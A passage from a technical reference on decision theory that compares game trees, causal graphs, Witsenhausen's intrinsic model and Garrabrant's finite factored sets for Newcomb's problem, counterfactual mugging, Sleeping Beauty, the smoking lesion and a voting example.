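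### Three graphs with the same fork

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent choose the output of its decision-making function instead of a single physical act. Its graph for Newcomb's problem has a node for this output, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. The agent compares the results of setting this node to each value. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

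In the graph for causal decision theory, a predisposition affects both the act and the prediction. Setting the act cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the act and doesn't change the contents of the opaque box. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, however likely the opaque box is to be full. The two theories differ in whether the agent's choice sets the node at the top of the fork or only one of the nodes below it.

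In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) reaches the same fork while accepting causal decision theory. He distinguishes an action from the decision behind it (the agent's beliefs, desires and resulting intention). If the decision causes both the action and the prediction, a rational agent decides to take one box. Spohn also shows how to remove the decision node from the graph. This leaves an arrow from the action to the earlier prediction, which he explains as a trace of the common cause, not as backward causation.

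This leftover arrow is misleading if one uses the reduced graph to predict the effects of an intervention. Suppose an agent intends to take one box, but somebody pushes its hand so that it takes both. The opaque box is still full, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The graph with the fork predicts this correctly, but in the reduced graph, forcing the action would empty the box.

The three top nodes also represent different things. Hammond and colleagues' top node represents a decision rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares's represents the output of a mathematical function, which has no date or location. Spohn's top node represents a mental state that has to exist before the prediction. He therefore suggests that an agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He concedes that this step may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can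 reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion.

In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw both boxes full. The tree has one information set for seeing the second box full, which also contains the simulation's decision, and another for seeing it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise use a separate output node for each observation. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that takes only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty gets $990,010 on average, while an agent that always takes both gets $11,000.

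### Updateless decision theory as a game

An agent that picks a rule for each information set in advance, as in this example, follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Under this theory, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated before it observes anything. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) represents the theory with an ordinary one-player game tree, where the solution is the best behavioural strategy.

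A program could solve such games automatically. The model covers the absent-minded driver and problems in which several people share a goal but have different information. For the shared-goal problems, cousin_it places everyone's decisions one after another in a single tree and treats all the people as one player.

The model also covers counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. After tails, it asks the agent for, say, $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay after tails. The tree has a real request after tails and a simulated request after heads, both in the same information set. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth $0. An agent that considered only the tails branch would refuse.

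In a comment on the post, the researcher Scott Garrabrant objected that the model assumes an agent can randomise afresh at every node. Suppose that two identical copies of an agent in identical situations win only if they choose differently. They win half the time if each can randomise independently, but always lose if a single draw fixes the choice for both. Garrabrant thought that which model fits a real agent was an empirical question.

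cousin_it replied that the driver could simply toss a coin at each exit. Garrabrant accepted this, because the two exits only have to look the same to the driver, and the coin can land differently at each. But he pointed out that a deterministic program still can't beat a predictor that simulates it, unless it has an outside source of randomness. He suggested treating a randomising agent as a deterministic one with free access to a coin. If the modeller draws the coin tosses as chance nodes, the tree then shows whether copies share them and whether a predictor can foresee them.

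Fox and colleagues draw the same distinction in their graphs. If the agent randomises once at the outset, they add a node for the chosen plan, with arrows to all its decisions. They leave this node out if the agent randomises separately on each occasion.

### Sleeping Beauty both ways

The programmer who asked about the two coins also commented on someone else's decision-theory software, which seemed to use Bayesian networks. The programmer found the Sleeping Beauty problem easy to express as a tree but didn't see how to express it neatly as a network.

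In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and somebody tosses a fair coin. After heads, she wakes on Monday only. After tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first waking. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3.

A bet turns this into a decision problem. Each time she wakes, she can pay $c$ dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The tree starts with the coin toss and has one decision node after heads and two after tails, on Monday and Tuesday. (Strictly, the Tuesday choice needs two nodes, one for each Monday choice.) All of these nodes are in one information set. Always buying is worth

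$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2c) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{2}c,$$

so she should buy if the ticket costs less than 1/3 of a dollar. If only Monday's ticket counted, the break-even price would be 1/2. The tree gives both answers without assigning a probability to heads on waking.

The network for this bet has nodes for the policy, the coin, each day's choice and the payoff. Arrows run from the policy to both choices, and from the coin to Tuesday's choice, which takes the value "asleep" after heads. The coin and the two choices determine the payoff. The network gives the same break-even prices as the event tree, and the bet is straightforward in either form.

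Representing her belief takes more work, because the network has no variable for the waking she is currently in. One can add such a variable in at least two ways:

- **Random day:** choose Monday or Tuesday at random, independently of the coin, and add a variable for whether she is awake on that day. She is awake in three of the four equally likely cases, and only one of these has heads. Observing that she is awake gives heads a probability of 1/3.
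- **Random waking:** toss the coin, then choose one of the wakings that follow it at random. Monday after heads has probability 1/2, and the two wakings after tails have probability 1/4 each. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2.

A tree doesn't require this choice until someone asks for the probability of a node within the information set. AlephNeil derives that probability by supposing that Beauty's calendar shows a symbol, $\alpha$ on one day and $\beta$ on the other, and that she doesn't know which symbol means which day. After tails she is certain to see $\alpha$ at some point, but after heads she sees it with probability 1/2. The probability of heads given $\alpha$ is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. AlephNeil admits having no absolute justification for this method and mentions that picking a random waking would give 1/2.

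Cooper and colleagues show that Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. Their predictor, which is 75% accurate, tosses a coin, fills the box at random after heads, and simulates the agent after tails, so the agent makes one choice after heads and two after tails. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being in the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000, while in reality it costs the agent $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder, even by causal reasoning.

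### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and gives pleasure worth $1,000, while avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares show that renaming the variables turns the probabilities for Newcomb's problem into those for this one. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends corresponding choices in both problems, which here means not smoking.

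AlephNeil's tree for Newcomb's problem has a predictor at its root. For the smoking lesion problem, AlephNeil replaces the predictor with a chance node, since a lesion doesn't respond to the agent's policy. The agent can't see whether it has the lesion, so its decision nodes on the two branches are in one information set, and smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking on either branch. One commenter said this reframing seemed like cheating. The tree doesn't contain the correlation between the lesion and smoking, because the agent follows the same rule on both branches.

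The programmer guessed that a network could keep the correlation with a chain of two chance events, one for what the decision theory recommends and one for what the agent actually does. If the lesion sometimes makes the agent smoke against its theory's advice, the network can show this with an arrow from the lesion to the actual choice. A tree can show it too, with a chance node below each recommendation, but it needs separate copies of that node for people with and without the lesion.

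Yudkowsky and Soares use a more complicated graph in which the lesion determines the agent's preferences. The graph has one decision function for an agent that likes smoking and another for an agent that dislikes it, and the lesion determines which of them controls the act. The agent has to choose without knowing its own preferences. If $q$ is its probability of having the lesion, choosing to smoke gains it $1,000q$ dollars on average. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem badly confused. In a population that followed evidential decision theory, for example, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated.

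Spohn changes the story so that the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. The decision is then a common cause of smoking and cancer, as in his graph for Newcomb's problem. He concludes that a rational person would neither want to smoke nor smoke.

### Kosoy's policies and outcomes

In 2025, Vanessa Kosoy presented a formalism consisting of a set of outcomes, a set of policies, a loss for each outcome, and a rule for which outcomes are consistent with which policies. It doesn't start from a tree or a graph. For functional decision theory, the modeller also supplies a probability distribution over outcomes for each policy, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest expected loss. This keeps only the first of the demands on a translation from the start of this reference, which is that each policy gives every outcome the same probability before and after translation.

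Kosoy calls a problem "formally causal" if every event has the same probability under all policies consistent with it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition trivially, because no outcome is consistent with both taking one box and taking two. Counterfactual mugging does not meet it, because the agent never gets a chance to pay if the coin lands heads. Receiving the $10,000 is therefore consistent with both paying and refusing, but it is possible only under the policy of paying.

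Only evidential decision theory requires a tree in this formalism, because it must condition on reaching a particular decision point. In such a tree, each decision point has at most one earlier decision point and action leading to it, and no point can come before itself. Kosoy finds that the absent-minded driver problem has no such tree. Treating the exits as one decision point would make it come before itself, and treating them as two would let the driver use a different rule at each. Evidential decision theory therefore can't handle the problem without an extra theory of how likely the driver is to be at each exit.

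The driver still fits the rest of the formalism. Kosoy gives her one coin flip at each exit, so she can continue always, never, only on heads or only on tails. Letting the coin decide gives her an expected utility of 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 1.25, slightly less than the 4/3 she could get if she could choose the coin's bias.

### Logical uncertainty and identity

A tree treats an unknown event as a chance node, but some unknown facts are not matters of chance. Suppose a distant digit of pi replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging, with even digits counting as heads. A commenter on cousin_it's post drew the same tree as before, with probability 1/2 on each branch. cousin_it agreed that the tree gave the right answer but thought it wasn't formal enough, because one of the branches is logically impossible. An agent that calculated the digit would know which branch is impossible, and the modeller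 has to decide whether the agent's calculator would still work in that world. A Bayesian network with a node for the digit has the same problem.

cousin_it's model also excludes a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can work out what the predictor predicted. The commenter proposed a tree with one information set for each prediction. But if the agent does whatever the predictor predicts, either prediction would be correct, and the tree doesn't show which one the predictor makes. That depends on the details of the predictor's reasoning.

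Abram Demski notes in a comment on riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019) that a game tree can represent updateless decision theory in many standard problems, but takes the agent's identity as given. Wei Dai's own formulation avoids this by replacing "I choose this action" with a statement such as "this source code outputs this action". The agent then needs probabilities for logical statements, since its code can produce only one output. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume a graph that shows what depends on the output of the agent's decision function, and call finding such a graph perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

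In Neal's analysis of Newcomb's problem, the right choice depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal argues that a predictor could reach that accuracy with ordinary statistics about people, without simulating anybody. The prediction then belongs at a chance node, as the lesion does, and the agent should take both boxes. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious in the same way as the agent, the agent can't tell which of the two it is, and it should take one box.

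For a software agent, a designer can often check whether the predictor runs the agent's code on the same input. If it does, the simulated and real choices can share an information set. If the predictor uses only a rough model of the agent, its past accuracy doesn't determine whether to group its node with the agent's own choice or treat it as a chance node. In Newcomb's problem, grouping the nodes makes taking one box the best policy, while using a chance node makes taking both boxes best.

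## Factored models without a fixed order of events

The variables of a Bayesian network or influence diagram must have an order in which each one comes after its parents. Some trees don't allow such an order. Suppose Ann and Bo vote on a proposal, a fair coin decides who votes first, and the second voter hears the first vote. Whoever goes first approves with probability 0.6, and the other approves with probability 0.9 after an approval and 0.2 after a rejection. The tree has seven chance nodes (one for the coin, three for Ann's vote and three for Bo's) and eight leaves.

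Ann's vote influences Bo's after heads, and Bo's influences Ann's after tails, so merging each voter's three nodes into one variable creates a cycle. As with the two servers in the section on interventions, a network can match the probability of every leaf but gets interventions wrong. If the arrows run from the coin to both votes and from Ann's vote to Bo's, for example, forcing Bo to approve leaves Ann's chance of approving at 0.61. In the tree, her chance rises to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, because Ann hears Bo's vote when the coin lands tails.

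Hammond and colleagues' 2023 condition on intervention sets excludes this merge. Their 2021 conditions exclude it only if the votes are decisions, in which case Ann knows Bo's vote at some of her nodes but not at others.

One solution is to use different variables. A network with the variables Coin, First vote and Second vote needs just one arrow, from First vote to Second vote. But it has no single node for Ann's vote, so forcing her to approve means fixing First vote after heads and Second vote after tails. Two other kinds of model can keep Ann's vote as one variable without fixing the order.

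### Witsenhausen's intrinsic model

In 1971, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen introduced a model in which the order of events, if there is one, follows from what each decision-maker knows. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier adapted it to finite games in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) and extended it to infinite sets of actions in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2022).

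An agent in this model makes exactly one decision, and a player may control several agents. If $\Omega$ is the set of states of nature and agent $a$ chooses from the set $U_a$, the possible outcomes, called configurations, form the product

$$H = \Omega \times \prod_a U_a.$$

Each agent's information is a partition of $H$. The agent can tell two configurations apart if and only if they are in different cells, and its strategy assigns one action to each cell. For infinite sets, a sigma-field replaces the partition. It contains the events whose truth the agent can learn.

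If the votes are decisions, the voting problem has two agents and eight configurations, one for each leaf of the tree:

| Agent | Cells of the agent's partition |
|---|---|
| Ann | Heads; tails and Bo approves; tails and Bo rejects |
| Bo | Tails; heads and Ann approves; heads and Ann rejects |

Each agent corresponds to a decision node in an influence diagram, and each cell to a decision context. But different cells can depend on different variables. For example, Ann's "heads" cell contains configurations with both of Bo's possible votes, because she hasn't heard his vote at that point.

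### Solvability and causality

In a tree, one finds the outcome by following the chosen branches from the root. In Witsenhausen's model, one has to solve a set of equations. If agent $a$ has strategy $\lambda_a$ and the state of nature is $\omega$, the actions $u$ must satisfy

$$u_a = \lambda_a(\omega, u) \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

A model is solvable if these equations have exactly one solution for every state of nature and every choice of strategies. The voting problem is solvable. After heads, Ann's strategy gives her vote directly, and Bo's strategy then gives his. After tails, the order is reversed.

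Solvability can fail if each voter always hears the other's vote. If Ann copies Bo and Bo does the opposite of Ann, no pair of votes satisfies both strategies. If each copies the other, two pairs do. Heymann and colleagues prove that in a solvable model, an agent's information can't depend on its own action. For example, if Ann could observe her own vote before choosing it, the strategy "approve if I approve" would have two solutions.

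A model is causal if one can assign each configuration an order of the agents such that, at every step, nature and the actions so far determine who acts next and what that agent knows. In the voting problem, Ann acts first after heads and Bo acts first after tails, so no single order works for both.

Witsenhausen proved that every causal model is solvable and showed by counterexample that some solvable models are not causal. Heymann and colleagues illustrate the counterexample with three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each extends either their left hand to the left or their right hand to the right. If two hands touch, the third person hears a clap.

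Suppose Bob sits to Alice's right and Carol to Bob's right. If each person's strategy is to use the right hand after hearing a clap and the left hand otherwise, the only solution is that everyone uses the left hand and nobody hears a clap. If Alice switches to the opposite strategy, the only solution is that Alice and Carol use their right hands and Bob his left, so Carol hears Alice and Bob clap. Every other combination of strategies also has exactly one solution. But no tree can represent the game, because each person's information depends on what the other two do, so nobody can go first.

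### Kuhn's theorem when the order varies

A game in product form divides the agents among players and gives each player preferences. A player has perfect recall if each of its agents knows everything that the player's earlier agents knew and did. The order of these agents may differ between configurations. In the voting problem, a person who casts both votes in the order that the coin decides has perfect recall. If the votes are simultaneous, the person doesn't have perfect recall, because neither agent knows what the other did.

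Heymann and colleagues prove that Kuhn's theorem still holds under perfect recall, meaning that every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent. Suppose the person tosses a private coin in advance to decide whether to approve both times or reject both times. A behavioural strategy can do the same by tossing the coin at whichever vote comes first and copying that vote at the other. If the votes were simultaneous, it would need a separate toss for each, and the votes would disagree half the time.

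They also prove a converse for finite games that have a causal order for the player's agents and give each agent at least two options. If one of these agents doesn't know something that an earlier one knew or did, some mixed strategy has no equivalent behavioural strategy, at least for some strategies of the other players and some probabilities for nature.

Robert Aumann had already extended Kuhn's theorem to infinite sets of actions, but only for moves whose order is fixed in advance. In the new version, the order can vary, but each player can make only finitely many decisions. As stated, the behavioural strategy in the new version may depend on the other players' strategies and on nature's probabilities, whereas in a finite tree the same behavioural strategy works against all opponents.

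### Finite factored sets

In the product form, all chance events belong to a single set $\Omega$, so the model doesn't show which of them are independent. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) instead starts with independent sources of chance and derives the order of events from them.

A variable on a finite set $S$ is a partition of $S$, with one part for each value. A factorization of $S$ is a set of variables, called factors, such that each has at least two values and every combination of their values picks out exactly one element of $S$. The four outcomes of two coin flips have four factorizations:

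- the first flip and the second flip;
- the first flip and whether the two match;
- the second flip and whether the two match;
- a single factor with four values, which is called the trivial factorization.

The history $h(X)$ of a variable $X$ is the smallest set of factors that determines $X$. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and $X$ is before $Y$ if $h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$. If the factors are the two flips, each flip is strictly before the variable "match", whose history contains both. If the factors are instead the first flip and "match", the first flip is strictly before the second.

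Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent. The theorem also covers conditional independence, with a stricter definition of history. The factors in a variable's history given an event must determine the variable within that event, and the event must not create dependence between those factors and the remaining ones. For example, given that the two coins match, the history of the first flip contains both flips.

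Fair coins are a problem for this theory, as they were for stages. The first flip, the second flip and "match" are independent in pairs, but they can't all be orthogonal. The two flips determine "match", so its history can contain only factors from their histories. If "match" were orthogonal to both flips, it would share no factors with either, so its history would be empty and "match" could never vary. Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no reasonable way to handle a uniform distribution on four outcomes. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) treats the extra independence as a coincidence, because it disappears if one of the coins is slightly biased.

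The leaves of a tree often have no useful factorization. The size of $S$ is the product of the sizes of its factors, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization. Suppose that in the voting problem, a rejection by Ann after heads ends the process before Bo votes. The tree then has seven leaves, and the only factor is the leaf itself. Every nonconstant variable has this factor as its history, so no two of them are orthogonal and none is strictly before another, which means that the coin toss does not come strictly before the votes.

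A set of eight leaves has 1,681 factorizations, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the original voting tree, the coin can be a separate factor from the pair of votes, but the two votes can't be separate factors because they are dependent.

### One factor for every node

Garrabrant therefore allows the outcomes to be a partition of a larger factored set. Garrabrant and colleagues build such a set from any Bayesian network, with one factor for each variable and each assignment of values to its parents. Each variable takes its value from the factor that matches its parents' actual values. They prove that two sets of variables are d-separated in the network exactly when they are orthogonal in the factored set, and that one variable is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second.

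The same idea works for trees. Give every chance node its own factor, whose values are the node's branches with their usual probabilities, and make all the factors independent. Each element of the product selects a branch at every node, including nodes that the process never reaches, just as a pure strategy covers unreachable information sets. Following the selected branches from the root leads to one leaf, so the leaves form a partition of the product. The probability of a leaf $\ell$ is

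$$\Pr(\ell) = \prod_{v \text{ on the path to } \ell} p_v(\ell),$$

where $p_v(\ell)$ is the probability of the branch at $v$ that leads towards $\ell$. Factors for nodes off the path drop out because their probabilities sum to one.

The seven-leaf tree has six chance nodes, so the product has 2⁶ = 64 elements. Sixteen lead to the leaf where Ann's rejection ends the process, and eight lead to each of the other leaves.

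In the original voting tree, let $C$ be the coin's factor. Let $A$ be the factor for Ann's vote when she goes first, and let $A^+$ and $A^-$ be the factors for her vote after Bo approves or rejects. Define $B$, $B^+$ and $B^-$ in the same way for Bo.

| Variable | History | History given heads | History given tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's vote | $C, A, B, A^+, A^-$ | $A$ | $B, A^+, A^-$ |
| Bo's vote | $C, A, B, B^+, B^-$ | $A, B^+, B^-$ | $B$ |

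Neither vote's full history contains the other's, so neither vote is before the other overall. Given heads, Ann's vote is strictly before Bo's, and given tails the order is reversed. The factored set thus represents both orders without a cycle. Garrabrant defines this kind of conditional time but is unsure whether it has any important philosophical meaning.

Heymann and colleagues use a similar construction for decisions. They show that an agent can carry out a behavioural strategy by independently drawing an action in advance for each cell of its partition. One factor per information set is therefore enough for decisions if no path crosses the same set twice. The absent-minded driver problem violates this condition, so it still needs a separate factor for each exit.

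### When nodes can share a factor

Two chance nodes can share a factor without changing the probability of any leaf if they are in the same stage and no path passes through both. Nodes in the same stage have the same outcome probabilities, so one factor is correct for both. A path through both nodes would use that factor twice. For example, if two successive flips of a fair coin shared a factor, they would always match, and two heads would have probability 1/2 instead of 1/4.

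In the voting tree, $A$ can share a factor with $B$, $A^+$ with $B^+$, and $A^-$ with $B^-$. This reduces the number of factors from seven to four and the number of elements from 128 to 16. It also captures the independence of the first vote from the coin. The first vote's history is now a single factor unrelated to the coin, whereas with separate factors it was $C$, $A$ and $B$, so the first vote wasn't orthogonal to the coin. The four factors are the ones that Garrabrant and colleagues' construction gives for the network with the variables Coin, First vote and Second vote.

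Suppose no path in a staged tree meets the same stage twice. With one factor per stage, the independent distributions over the factors give exactly the leaf distributions that the staged tree allows. Garrabrant's theorem then implies that comparing histories finds every independence that holds throughout the staged tree's model, including those that d-separation misses. In the recorder example, the tree has eight stages, and the sensor's history is its own factor. The siren's history consists of the switch and four other factors, none of which is the sensor's, so the sensor and siren are orthogonal. However, the product of the factors has 256 elements for a tree with only 16 leaves, and its size grows exponentially with the number of stages.

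Sharing can also change the answers to counterfactual questions without changing the probability of any leaf. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann approves. Would Bo have approved if the coin had landed tails? To answer this, we change the coin's factor and keep the rest. With separate factors, Ann's vote carries no information about $B$, so the probability that Bo would have approved is 0.6. With shared factors, he would certainly have approved.

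Whether two voters in the same stage should share a factor depends on why they have the same chance of approving. They should share one if the reason is that 60% of proposals are good and both voters recognise a good one, but not if they make up their minds separately.

Sharing factors also complicates interventions. With separate factors, setting $A$, $A^+$ and $A^-$ to "approve" forces Ann to approve, and Bo then approves with probability 0.75. If Bo's nodes share Ann's factors, the same change makes him approve with certainty. To avoid this, nodes should share a factor only if they belong to the same intervention set.

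### Comparison with a directed graph

The product form can represent the voting problem without splitting either vote into several variables, which a directed graph can't do. But one has to check that a product-form model is solvable, whereas a directed graph without cycles always is. Its partitions can also be large, because $n$ two-valued decisions give at least $2^n$ configurations, while an influence diagram lists only the parents of each decision.

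Factored sets handle variables that are functions of other variables better than directed graphs do. Suppose a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas with some random error, and the temperature is a function of the energies of the gas particles. The reading is then independent of the energies given the temperature, and independent of the temperature given the energies. By the rules of d-separation, any directed graph on these three variables that shows both independences also implies that the reading is independent of the temperature and the energies altogether, which is false. A factored set can show both without that implication. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some directed graph shows exactly the independences of a distribution, some factored set does too, and that the converse is false.

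Variables in a factored set have an order in time but no parents. Garrabrant hopes that this will make the theory suitable for continuous time, where no event comes immediately before another. But the lack of parents also makes interventions harder to define. Changing a variable has a clear meaning in a factored set if its value determines every factor in its history. The coin meets this condition, but Ann's vote doesn't, because many combinations of its five factors lead her to approve. In a directed graph, the modeller avoids the problem by cutting the arrows into her vote. In a factored set built from a tree, the modeller can get the same result by recording which factors belong to her.

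Garrabrant also uses orthogonality to define when an agent observes an event. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the event happens, and if the event doesn't happen, the choice must make no difference to anything the agent cares about. Under this definition, the agent in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem doesn't observe that the second box is full, because its choice affects whether the predictor fills it. In counterfactual mugging, the agent doesn't observe that the coin landed tails, because its willingness to pay affects what it receives after heads. This agrees with the tree for counterfactual mugging, in which the agent's information set includes a node after heads.
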